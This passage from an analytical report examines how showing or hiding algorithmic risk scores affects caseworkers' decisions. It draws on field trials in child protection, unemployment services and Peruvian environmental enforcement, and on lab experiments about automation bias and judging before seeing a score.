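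The transcripts fit the idea that a judgement people have already made is hard to change. One caseworker admitted that a score had surprised them, but said the scores mostly did not change what they thought. Opening the score last seems to have kept the teams from anchoring on the model, but they still anchored on their own first view, and the score rarely helped when that view was wrong.

### Showing the score at one stage only

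Allegheny shows the score to screeners but not to investigators, which suits their different jobs. A screener has less than an hour to consider a caller's account and more records than anyone can read in that time, so a summary is useful. An investigator has up to 60 days, visits the home and talks to teachers and relatives. The score doesn't include what the investigator learns, and a family can lose its child if a mistake is made at this stage.

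However, the division requires two officials. At UWV, the employee who reads the file also decides whether to offer support, so the agency has nobody earlier in the process to show the score to. Adding someone would take staff time. It would also give the second official a colleague's opinion to defer to, which was a weakness of Amsterdam's Smart Check and still is one in Allegheny.

Hiding the score from investigators can also leave errors in the data uncorrected. The department acknowledges that the tool can miss information stored under a duplicate record. Suppose an investigator learns that a mother has a second record under her maiden name, with four earlier reports. The investigator doesn't know that the score left those reports out, and the screener, who saw the score, never hears about the second record. Unless someone merges the two records, the next report about the family will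 score too low again. The county could avoid this by letting investigators see the score and the data behind it after they have recorded their findings, when the score can no longer influence them.

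## Field trials: caseworkers with and without the algorithm's output

Allegheny gave its score to every screener at the same time, but agencies elsewhere have shown an algorithm's output in some cases and withheld it in others over the same period. Two American counties did this with child-protection scores, and a Swiss canton did it with predictions of how long people would stay unemployed. Peru's environmental enforcement agency instead compared cases that an algorithm assigned to staff with cases that managers assigned.

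### Northampton County

Northampton County, also in Pennsylvania, receives about 8,000 calls a year on its child-abuse hotline. It commissioned a tool from the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland, which had led the team that developed Allegheny's. The county's announcement, *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool*, published by The Valley Ledger, describes a score estimating how likely a family is to be involved with child welfare in the long term. Supervisors would still decide which reports to investigate.

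*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) tested a risk score on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors saw either the usual case records alone or the records with the score, chosen at random. When they saw the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care, and more received services. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

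This is the strongest evidence so far that hiding a score can have a downside. The teachers, doctors and neighbours who report families don't see the score, so it can't have influenced them directly. Later referrals are therefore a more independent measure than placements, which depend partly on the agency's own decisions.

But the drop in referrals may reflect more foster placements rather than safer homes, because a child in foster care is less likely to be the subject of a new report about the parents. Suppose 30% of high-risk children who stay at home are reported again, and none of those in foster care. If the score raises the share in foster care from 10% to 16%, the share reported again falls from 27% to about 25%, even if nothing improves for the children at home. Later referrals also don't measure whether the extra placements were right.

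The finding on race also leaves room for a change in either direction. If supervisors saw the score for half the referrals, a fifth of the children were Black and staff investigated half of all referrals (invented figures), the 95% margin for a change in the racial gap in investigations would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 475 + 2 × 0.25 / 1,900) = 7 percentage points.

A trial of this size could easily miss a change like the 3.3-point reduction that Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated for Allegheny.

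*Better Together?* supports showing scores, and it measures harm more directly, using hospital records. The experiment randomised child-protection workers' access to an algorithm when they decided which cases to investigate. Access reduced child injuries by 29%, and the agency also investigated Black children less. Workers with access paid closer attention to other information that the algorithm emphasised, which is the opposite of what automation bias would predict.

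Showing a score does not always have such effects. The Douglas County transcripts, where only two decisions changed, came from a larger randomised trial. Eiermann and colleagues describe that trial's overall impact as uneven and unexpectedly modest.

### A score for the morning teams

In another large county in the western United States, a technical fault meant that the case management system could display a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this fault to study the score's effects. Vaithianathan works at the centre that built Northampton's tool.

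A team of up to four people has an hour to discuss as many as four referrals. It can close a referral, send it for an informal assessment or order a formal investigation. The choice matters to parents because a formal finding of abuse usually puts them on a state register and can bar them from certain jobs. From December 2021, the supervisor leading a morning meeting could open a screen showing a score from 1 to 20, a colour from green to red and a category from "very low" to "very high". The model predicted whether a child would be removed from the home within two years. It relied mostly on the household's history with child welfare and did not use the new allegation.

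The evidence on the score's effects comes from far fewer observations than the roughly 130,000 mentioned in the abstract, where each observation is one child on one referral. The comparison of morning and afternoon meetings uses 12,243 observations, and the main estimates use 6,845.

The abstract also describes a difference-in-differences design, which would cancel out lasting differences between morning and afternoon decisions by comparing how each changed after the score was introduced. But the researchers acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that they could not use this design, because they could not reliably tell morning from afternoon meetings before the score was introduced.

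The missing data matter because the score's apparent effect depends on how much the morning and afternoon teams differed before it arrived. Afterward, morning teams sent 48% of referrals for an assessment or investigation and afternoon teams sent 37%, a gap of 11 percentage points, although the average score was 11 for both. An earlier gap of 15 points would suggest that the score reduced morning interventions by four points, while an earlier gap of 8 points would suggest that it increased them by three.

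Haim and Vaithianathan instead adjust for the supervisor, the date, the type of allegation and other facts. The table shows, in percentage points, what their fullest model implies for referrals on which the team used the tool.

| Risk category | Any response | Formal investigation | Informal assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 | +6.2 | −8.0 |
| Low | −9.1 | −1.4 | −7.7 |
| Medium | −8.6 | +5.6 | −14.2 |
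| High | −4.2 | +5.7 | −9.9 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +0.6 | −2.2 |

The first column of results fits the researchers' main conclusion that teams with the score closed more of the less risky referrals and did not pursue more of the riskier ones. The evidence is weak, though, because the low and medium categories differ from the very low one only at the 10% significance level.

The other two columns don't match the abstract, which reports a shift towards the less intrusive track. A simpler model without adjustments shows that shift for low-risk referrals, with formal investigations down 16 points and informal assessments up 2. After the adjustments, most of the drop in formal investigations disappears and informal assessments fall in every category.

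Supervisors also chose whether to open the score, which makes these figures harder to interpret. If a supervisor opened it mainly for referrals that were hard to judge, the cases where the score was opened would be harder than the others. The raw figures also differ in direction from the model's result. Across the 12,243 observations, teams that used the tool responded to 46% of referrals and the others to 39%.

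The study's test of the colours depends less on such choices. Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just below and just above each boundary between categories. These families have almost the same predicted risk, so a sudden jump in investigations at a boundary would suggest that staff were reacting to the label. At the boundary between orange and red, teams responded more often to referrals just inside the red category, and more often with a formal investigation. Most other boundaries made no difference.

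This is closer to evidence of anchoring on a label than anything in the Allegheny data, and it fits the Douglas County transcripts, in which caseworkers noticed extreme scores and ignored middling ones. But the researchers also found an unexplained drop in responses where "very low" becomes "low". They ran eight tests, one for each combination of four boundaries and two outcomes. If the tests were independent and the colours had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

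The study provides little evidence on whether children were safer when teams used the tool. Removals within 75 days were more common with the tool (0.36%) than without it (0.13%), but those rates represent only about 16 and 10 children. Within two years, the removal rates were 2.1% with the tool and 1.7% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The effects on decisions were strongest in the first months and then faded, even though staff used the tool more and more. Staff may have learned to disregard the score, or they may have learned from it. Caseworkers sign up for meetings as their schedules allow, so someone who noticed in the morning how much weight the model gave to family history could apply that lesson in an afternoon meeting without the score. Decisions in the two kinds of meeting would then become more alike because the score had influenced both. The researchers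 think staff used the tool too rarely to learn this much from it.

### Unemployment predictions in Fribourg

In the child-protection studies, the score informed a decision about whether to intervene. The employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg instead hoped predictions would change how caseworkers divided their time, so that people at risk of long-term unemployment would be identified early and given more support. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses the resulting experiment, which covered 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014.

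At the first meeting, the caseworker recorded impressions of the job seeker, such as motivation and the quality of applications, and estimated how long the person would be out of work. The algorithm made its own prediction for every job seeker from those impressions and administrative data, about 250 variables in all. Caseworkers saw the prediction for only a random half of their clients, on a "barometer" that sorted people into risk categories.

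Caseworkers gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so the researchers could compare the two. For the clients whose predictions they saw, caseworkers had estimated an average of 139 days of unemployment, while the algorithm had predicted 158. Neither set of estimates was precise for individual clients. The algorithm's average error ranged from 58 to 93 days, depending on the client's age, gender and language region.

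Caseworkers revised their expectations after seeing a prediction, but from the canton's point of view they put the extra effort into the wrong group. When the algorithm predicted a short spell of unemployment, they were significantly more likely to schedule a second meeting within a month. Those clients became willing to accept lower wages and left unemployment sooner, though their eventual wages were no different. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected the client to find work soon.

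### Why easy cases got more attention

Arni and Körtner attribute this to caseworkers' wish to avoid blame. The national system rates employment offices on how quickly people return to work, how many stay unemployed for long, how many use up their benefits and how many come back. Supervisors discuss these results with caseworkers, mostly without formal targets. Normally a supervisor can't tell whether a client stayed unemployed because the caseworker did too little or because the case was hard. With a prediction on file, the supervisor can compare it with the result.

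Suppose two clients both find a job after 120 days, but the algorithm had predicted 70 days for one and 180 for the other. The supervisor may ask what went wrong with the first client but has no reason to ask about the second. An extra meeting might have brought the first client's time down to 70 days, while the second would have beaten the prediction without one. If the caseworker privately expects a client with a 70-day prediction to need 200 days, an extra meeting won't be enough, and the caseworker may not arrange one. This would explain why the effect was largest when the algorithm and the caseworker both predicted a short spell of unemployment.

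The researchers reject the more familiar explanation, cream-skimming, in which staff concentrate on easy clients because those clients produce good results for little work. That incentive exists with or without an algorithm. If it explained the behaviour, caseworkers should also have favoured clients they themselves expected to find work soon, even without seeing a prediction. The researchers found no sign of this.

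They also distinguish their account from research on judges who receive bail recommendations. A judge who follows a recommendation can point to it to deflect blame if the defendant reoffends. Fribourg's algorithm only predicted a result, which the caseworker could fall short of.

The evidence against cream-skimming is good but does not rule it out. Caseworkers may favour an easy client only once the algorithm confirms their own guess, because they don't trust that guess enough to act on it alone. This would also make the effect largest where caseworker and algorithm agree, even if caseworkers had no fear of blame. A trial could separate the explanations by showing predictions to caseworkers but not to their supervisors. If caseworkers still favoured easy clients, fear of blame could not be the reason.

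The design may also exaggerate the effect, because each caseworker had clients in both halves of the experiment. Suppose caseworkers would normally see half of their easy clients again within a month. If they move some of those meetings from clients without a visible prediction to clients with one, the shares might become 45% and 55%. The experiment would show a 10-point difference, even though the total number of meetings with easy clients stayed the same.

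Even so, the Swiss result adds a reason for hiding predictions besides anchoring. A caseworker can judge every client correctly and still spend time on the wrong ones. If Arni and Körtner are right, it also matters who else can see the prediction. If an agency hid it from caseworkers but let supervisors use it, caseworkers could no longer aim for it, but supervisors would be judging them against a standard they had never seen.

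Another option is to have the prediction trigger a fixed step. UWV does this with the *Job scout*, where a low score brings the interview forward. A caseworker can't shift that interview to an easier client, but could still do so with later meetings.

### Case distribution in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, used an algorithm to assign each case to a staff member. The agency's legal analysts prepare sanctions against companies, and each case requires three formal documents. After notifying a company of the charges, the agency has nine months to finish the case before it expires, or twelve with an extension. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary analysts.

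The algorithm allocated cases to analysts and did not estimate whether a company had broken the rules. It used each case's complexity, legal deadline and the number of days each document was likely to take, and tried to fit as much work as possible into each analyst's available time. This is called a knapsack problem, after the task of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. If an analyst has 60 working days and the waiting cases need 35, 25, 20 and 15 days, the best list contains the last three, because choosing the 35-day case leaves room for only one other. OEFA generated at least a hundred possible allocations and chose the one with the highest projected output that left few cases at risk of expiring.

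Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, report an experiment with 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The algorithm drew up a list of cases for every analyst. OEFA then erased the lists for a randomly chosen group and had managers assign the same cases at their own discretion. All analysts received their lists as Excel spreadsheets, as they always had, and the description of the experiment does not mention whether anyone told them who had compiled the lists.

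By the end of December 2023, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases that managers had distributed and 37.8% of those on the algorithm's lists. After adjustment for differences between cases and analysts, the gap was 5.0 percentage points (standard error 2.6), with a 95% interval from about 10 points to zero. The researchers also simulated 1,000 random reshuffles of the assignment, and about 7% of them produced a gap this large. The algorithm probably slowed the work, but the trial doesn't firmly establish that it did.

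The likely reason is that managers knew their staff. When managers distributed the cases, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex one. The difference was only 3 points on the algorithm's lists. Nearly all the lost output came from complex cases, where the share finished on time fell by 9.5 points, compared with 0.8 for simple ones. The algorithm had data on which cases were complex, but not on how well an analyst wrote or coped with deadlines.

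The managers may have had an unusually easy task, because they assigned cases to fewer than half of the analysts and could think longer about each. Before the work began, OEFA also cancelled 7 of the 46 lists meant for the managers' group, compared with 2 of the 58 meant for the algorithm's group. Fines and appeals did not differ between the groups, so there is no sign that managers gained speed by sacrificing quality.

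The Peruvian result makes it harder for an agency that wants blind review to decide how to assign files. Random assignment prevents caseworkers from inferring anything from the files they receive, but it sends some of the hardest files to the newest staff. A team leader who knows the scores could match files to people, but an experienced caseworker would soon realise that they were getting the files the model rated highest. The leader can avoid this by matching on something visible in the file, such as the number of documents, instead of the score.

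The trial also included a small test in which OEFA showed analysts suggested completion dates for some cases, chosen at random, but not for others. Analysts with lists from managers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to finish a case on time if it had a date. For cases on the algorithm's lists, the difference was 0.5 points and could be due to chance.

A date can lead an analyst to work on a case first, even though it comes with no reasons. But it may not increase the number of cases finished, because an analyst who finishes six of fifteen either way may simply choose the six with dates. On the managers' lists, analysts with a larger share of dated cases did finish more, but the managers had decided who got those cases and may have given them to faster workers.

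### Showing a score and selecting a case

Only some of these comparisons are about displaying a score, and none is about choosing whom to examine.

| Study | What staff saw in one group only | Who or what chose the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Northampton | Score | People who called the hotline, in both groups |
| Morning and afternoon teams | Score, colour and category | People who reported a family, in both groups |
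| Fribourg | Predicted length of unemployment | Job seekers who registered, in both groups |
| Peru | Suggested dates, for some cases | The agency's backlog, in both groups |

This limits what the Northampton trial can show about an agency like UWV. Northampton supervisors receive reports on high-risk and low-risk families mixed together, and the score helps them pick out the high-risk ones. At UWV, employees receive files that the model has already selected as high-risk, plus some random additions. Hiding the score there only prevents them from knowing how the selected files differ in risk and which files are random. It therefore probably does less harm than in Northampton, although nobody has measured this.

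None of the trials compared a flag with per-feature scores either. Agencies ran them to find out whether a tool would help, so they compared staff who had its output with staff who had none. A flag would have made little sense because the model had not selected the cases. The screens in the western county and Fribourg showed an overall result without a breakdown, and the Northampton trial tested access to a score.

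Comparing different displays would also take far more cases. Per-feature scores mainly help when the model has used wrong data, as with the late registration in the housing claim. If such an error would change the decision in one file in fifty, even caseworkers who caught every one would change only 2% of decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference when staff investigate about half of all cases, each group needs

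2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02² = 9,800 cases.

A trial in which one group of caseworkers sees a flag and the other sees per-feature scores would need 19,600 referrals in total. At Northampton's rate of 4,752 referrals in 14 months, that would take almost five years. An agency could shorten the trial by studying only files that it already knows contain errors. It would then have to correct the errors before they affected anyone, so caseworkers would be reviewing copies of the files, and their decisions would not affect the people in them.

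## Experiments on scores, explanations and the order in which people see them

Experimenters can compare displays with far fewer cases than a field trial needs, because they deliberately include cases the model gets wrong. They give every participant the same cases and vary only what participants see or when they see it. A few hundred people can be enough. But most participants are volunteers who spend about a minute on each case and face no consequences for a wrong answer.

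### Advice that fits a stereotype

In a series of Dutch experiments, participants evaluated teachers. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

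Even if people give an algorithm and an expert equal weight, both may still lead them to decide very differently than they would have alone. This finding therefore gives agencies little reason to show scores, but it adds to the worry about Amsterdam's Smart Check, where investigators received files that a colleague had already judged worth investigating.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction. Suppose a model wrongly flags 60 people in each of two groups, and caseworkers overrule 50 of those flags in the first group but only 40 in the second. Ten people in the first group and 20 in the second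 would then face a needless investigation, a difference that an audit of the scores alone would miss.

When the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, they did not find selective adherence. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could return as memory of the scandal fades, but the experiment can't rule out that other differences between officials and the public explain the result.

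Selective adherence may be part of a wider tendency. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Lin et al., 2026) summarises research in which people often discounted advice far from their own first judgement and more readily accepted advice that fitted what they already believed. A caseworker who already suspects a claimant would then find a high score easy to accept. But in one of the cited studies, clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they had strongly disagreed with it. An unmarked file gives the caseworker no advice to follow selectively, although they can still act on the stereotype itself.

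### Visible weights and overlooked oddities

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether per-feature scores help people notice when a model has gone wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. The model added up dollar amounts, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment.

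In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the real price each time, and then estimated twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model could not adjust for. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $350,000 each, or $700,000 in total, to the predicted price.

Participants who saw the model's weights stayed closer to that inflated price than those who saw only its prediction. The other unusual apartment was a real one, so the researchers could compare estimates with its sale price. Participants without any model came closest, and those who saw the weights did worst. On ordinary apartments the model helped, though participants would have done better by copying its predictions. Seeing the weights did not make them follow the model more closely on those apartments. A second experiment with 750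 people and lower prices gave much the same results.

The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they showed some participants a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

The housing claim had a wrong registration date, whereas the apartment data were correct but the weight did not suit the case. Even so, the apartment participants overlooked information they needed that was on the screen, and a caseworker might overlook "late reporting +25" in the same way.

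A warning about unusual cases may therefore be more useful than a list of weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to recognise such cases. Rotterdam could have used one for welfare recipients under 27, because its training data included only 52 of them. If an agency put these warnings on every unusual file, whether or not the model had selected it, caseworkers would learn where the model was unreliable without learning the score.

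### Explanations that people don't read

Across published experiments, adding an explanation to a model's recommendation improves decisions only slightly on average, and studies with weaker methods tend to report larger gains. One reason may be that people often don't read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Their participants played staff in a university's student support office. They looked at the grades, background and tuition payments of 15 students, predicted who would drop out, saw an AI's prediction and gave a final answer. Some got no explanation, and the others saw the most important features as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

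To catch careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the second step in 45% of all cases. Other things equal, they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The AI always agreed with them in the trials that contained the hidden instruction.

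Participants who skipped the explanation did not do worse, as a glance at the grades was often enough. Of the final answers given in under two seconds, 75% were right, compared with 67% of those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people hesitated over students who were harder to judge. In a benefit file, though, the explanation may be the only place where a fault in the model's data shows up, and caseworkers are least likely to read it when the score matches what they already think. Similarly, some of the Colorado teams ended their discussions when a score matched their view.

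### Warning people about errors

Agencies commonly respond to automation bias with training and instructions, as Amsterdam did. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two such instructions on 93 people, mostly psychology students, acting as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated their suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each task: the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover the errors only by opening applicants' individual pages.

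One group read only about how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that its members should check all the relevant information. The third read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
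| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning led people to check more. For the first job, they opened almost twice as many detail pages. For the second job, the gap was similar but not statistically significant, though they spent more time on the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot. The extra checking did not lead them to choose better applicants. The groups got more than four out of five right, so there was little room for improvement, and a harder task might have shown a benefit.

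Warned participants also rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. Part of the difference may be an accurate report of the extra work rather than false confidence, because the rating included statements about whether they had considered all the information and checked the dashboard's assessments.

The responsibility notice did not significantly affect participants' checking or choices. This casts doubt on the approach of agencies that rely on telling officials that the decision is theirs. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that found accountability to other people reduced automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that everyone in an experiment already expects the researchers to evaluate them, so a notice adds little. A caseworker whose supervisor reads their files may react differently.

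The experiment also varied how much the dashboard condensed its assessment. Half the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant on the first page, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Kupfer and colleagues advise against the single percentage because it doesn't tell people enough to decide and may encourage automation bias. Their results support the first reason better than the second. People who saw the percentage left the first page sooner (for the first job, after an average of 106 seconds instead of 181) and looked for details elsewhere, but they opened as many pages as the others and chose equally well. These results count against giving staff a summary without the material behind it, but they don't show that a caseworker who has the whole file decides worse after also seeing a score.

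Letting staff experience a system's errors may work better than warning them. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies in which people who had encountered a system's mistakes during training relied on it less afterwards. They suggest planting errors in systems already in use and pointing them out when staff miss them. A benefits agency could do this with copies of closed files, so that no claimant is harmed by a deliberately wrong score.

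### Judging first and seeing the score afterwards

An agency can also hide the score only until the caseworker has reached a judgement. The caseworker reads an unmarked file and records a conclusion with reasons. The software locks this record and then displays the score, with or without per-feature scores. The caseworker can keep the first conclusion or revise it.

In the housing claim, the caseworker would see the 25 points for lateness only after concluding that the claimant had reported the change on time. They could then report that the mail room's mistake had caused the selection, which they couldn't do if the score stayed hidden permanently.

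Experiments from around 2020 made this procedure look promising. Green and Chen found that it improved decisions made with an algorithm's help, according to a summary by Spillner and colleagues. Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they see advice, including judging first, and found that these reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants liked them less. Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, which is an improvement only where the AI is wrong.

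Results from the apartment study suggest the same thing. In its third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model. This time, those who later saw the weights were as good at correcting the large errors as those who did not. The researchers think that making a first estimate may have helped people notice the surplus bathrooms. But this explanation rests on comparing separate experiments that also differed in other ways. For instance, participants in the third could see their first estimate while making the final one.

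Recent direct comparisons have produced conflicting results. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. One group had no help, another could consult ChatGPT immediately, and a third could consult it only after answering alone.

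| Group | Correct answers | Prompts used per person |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 33.0% | None available |
| ChatGPT available at once | 48.8% | 0.63 |
| Own answer first, then ChatGPT | 38.5% at first, 66.7% finally | 1.33 |

The difference between the last two groups is about 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 34. Much of it may come from how often people asked for help. Participants had three ready-made prompts for each puzzle, and those who could ask at once used fewer than one on average across both puzzles. A caseworker's screen would normally display the score without a request, so judging first could not help in this way. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment can't show whether people resist wrong advice.

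In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) used the student-support task with 300 participants to compare people who judged each student before seeing the AI's prediction with people who saw it immediately. The AI was wrong about 4 of the 15 students. Judging first made people more likely to accept its wrong predictions in this task.

The result depends on how people reacted to those four students, so it may not hold for other cases. The measure also counts every wrong answer that matches the AI's, even if the person would have given it without help. People who reach the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's answer may be reassured by the match, and having already committed to an answer could make them less willing to reconsider. This would explain the increase, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

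### Whether people revise well

In the 2025 analysis, people were right about 65.5% of the students before seeing the AI's prediction and about 72.3% afterwards. They would have done about as well by copying the AI, which was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73.3%. This analysis and the 2026 comparison appear to share some participants, so they are not fully independent.

The net improvement conceals changes in both directions. The researchers' test statistic, 91.18, is the square of the net gain divided by the number of answers that changed between right and wrong. The net gain was 6.8% of 3,544 answers, or 241, so the number of changes was about

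241² / 91.18 = 637.

About 439 of these revisions went from wrong to right and 198 from right to wrong, a ratio of roughly 2 to 1. If people and the AI had made their errors independently, the AI would have been right in about 59% of disagreements, and switching at random would have produced a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. Participants seem to have had some sense of when to switch, although their errors and the AI's were probably not independent.

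Experts do not necessarily revise better. *Stuck on Suggestions* studied pathology experts who assessed cases with and without AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measures the pull of advice by how far people move towards it. If a caseworker first puts the chance of undeclared income at 20%, sees an estimate of 85% and settles on 50%, the weight of the advice is

(50 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.46.

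The pathology experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51. A weight of about half can be reasonable, because averaging two equally good independent estimates usually improves on either. But of 67 reversals towards the AI's advice, 29 corrected an error and 38 overturned a right answer. With so few reversals, the true split could easily be even, but even then the experts would have gained nothing by changing their minds.

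Changing a conclusion after seeing the score is even riskier when the same model selected the files, because the exact score then adds less information. In Rotterdam, about two-thirds of the people the model selected had probably done nothing wrong. A caseworker there who found a file in order and then changed that conclusion because of a high score would usually have been wrong. An agency could require caseworkers to point to something they had missed in the file before they change a conclusion. They could then reread a document because of a high score, but could not change the conclusion because of the score alone.

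### How independent the first judgement is

Hiding the score until the caseworker has written something down does not guarantee an independent judgement. In a pilot for the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants estimated the price of one apartment, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate and moved on to the next. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model soon made first estimates closer to predictions they had not yet seen. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the model's prices per bathroom and square foot and were applying them. In the main experiment, participants therefore made all their first estimates before seeing the model.

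A caseworker can't do that, because new files arrive every week. After a few months of seeing "late reporting +25", they may treat lateness as suspicious before opening the score. Teaching staff the model's weights, the suggested compromise between independence and understanding, could have the same effect even if scores are permanently hidden. A list of features without weights should have a weaker effect, but the pilot did not test one.

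Staff who absorb a model's weights will judge better if those weights are good. But the agency can then no longer treat a caseworker's agreement with the model as two separate opinions, or use caseworkers' first judgements to estimate what they would do without the model. It could keep a comparison group by never showing scores to some caseworkers.

### The cost in time

In the student-support task, the second step took a median of 6 seconds and an average of 13. Other things equal, it took about four times as long with a written explanation as with none. These times are a poor guide to how much time an agency would need, since a caseworker would have to write down reasons and perhaps reopen documents. Suppose a file takes 45 minutes, recording the first judgement adds two minutes and reviewing the score adds three. Each file then takes 50 minutes, and the caseworker completes nine files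 in the time that ten used to take.

A caseworker with a backlog could avoid most of the work of making a first judgement by typing "no findings" to unlock the score. Volunteers had little reason to do this. Participants in the experiment by Hussein Keke and colleagues could skip the first answer, but did so only once. An agency would have to check how often first judgements are empty or identical, and how often caseworkers change them within seconds of seeing the score.

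Staff may also dislike the procedure, as Buçinca and colleagues' participants did. But Kupfer and colleagues report that in an earlier recruitment experiment, people who studied the applicants before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions than people who saw the ranking first. Professional staff may value reaching their own view more than online volunteers do.

### Volunteers and caseworkers

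Experiments on lay volunteers probably overstate how readily trained caseworkers accept wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments on automation bias. Several that found this bias tested crowd workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether someone would reoffend. Four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and three others with such experts found much weaker evidence of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets at the military academy West Point in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than that, and rejecting correct advice would matter more to an agency worried about missed cases.

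Stakes also seem to make people less compliant. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying participants for correct answers made them more likely to override the AI's advice, which improved their accuracy. They were still less willing to withhold judgement than without advice. Benefit staff often need to withhold judgement, because the right response to an incomplete file may be to ask for another document. Most of the experiments described here force a choice, so they would not show how a score affects people's willingness to withhold judgement.

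Heavy caseloads, however, may make caseworkers rely more on scores. The pathology experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. A welfare file is more complex than a table of grades, and the caseworker may have dozens waiting.

The mix of cases differs as well. In the student-support task the AI was right nearly three-quarters of the time, whereas most files that a fraud model selects may contain no fraud. In one model in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), people respond more to scores when they see them on a larger share of their cases. In another, they respond less when high-risk predictions are more common, because they have limited capacity to act on them. The paper assumes these effects rather than measuring them,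 but its models show how an experiment that displays scores on half of a balanced set of cases could mislead an agency planning to display them on every file in a high-risk pile.

The effect of personal liability is harder to judge because it could work in either direction. A caseworker who must defend a decision may read the file more carefully. But one who closes a file with a score of 95 can expect awkward questions if fraud is found later, while one who investigates an innocent claimant can point to the score. Paying participants for correct answers or giving them a notice about legal responsibility does not reproduce this asymmetry. Having caseworkers judge the case before they see the score does not remove it either, because they still see the score before the decision becomes final. An agency could show the score only after the final decision, as Allegheny could for its investigators,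 so that the record would show the caseworker did not know the score when they closed the file.

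## The Dutch proposal for blind review and the rules on human intervention

In May 2025 Michiel van Nispen, a Socialist member of the Dutch lower house, proposed that officials throughout the public sector review algorithm-selected cases blind wherever possible. He expected this to guarantee meaningful human intervention, meaning review by a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different result from the system. The house agreed, but the government made blind review optional for agencies, partly for legal reasons. European data protection law gives agencies grounds to hide the score from the person who decides, but the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wants that person to check whether the selection was justified.

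### The motion

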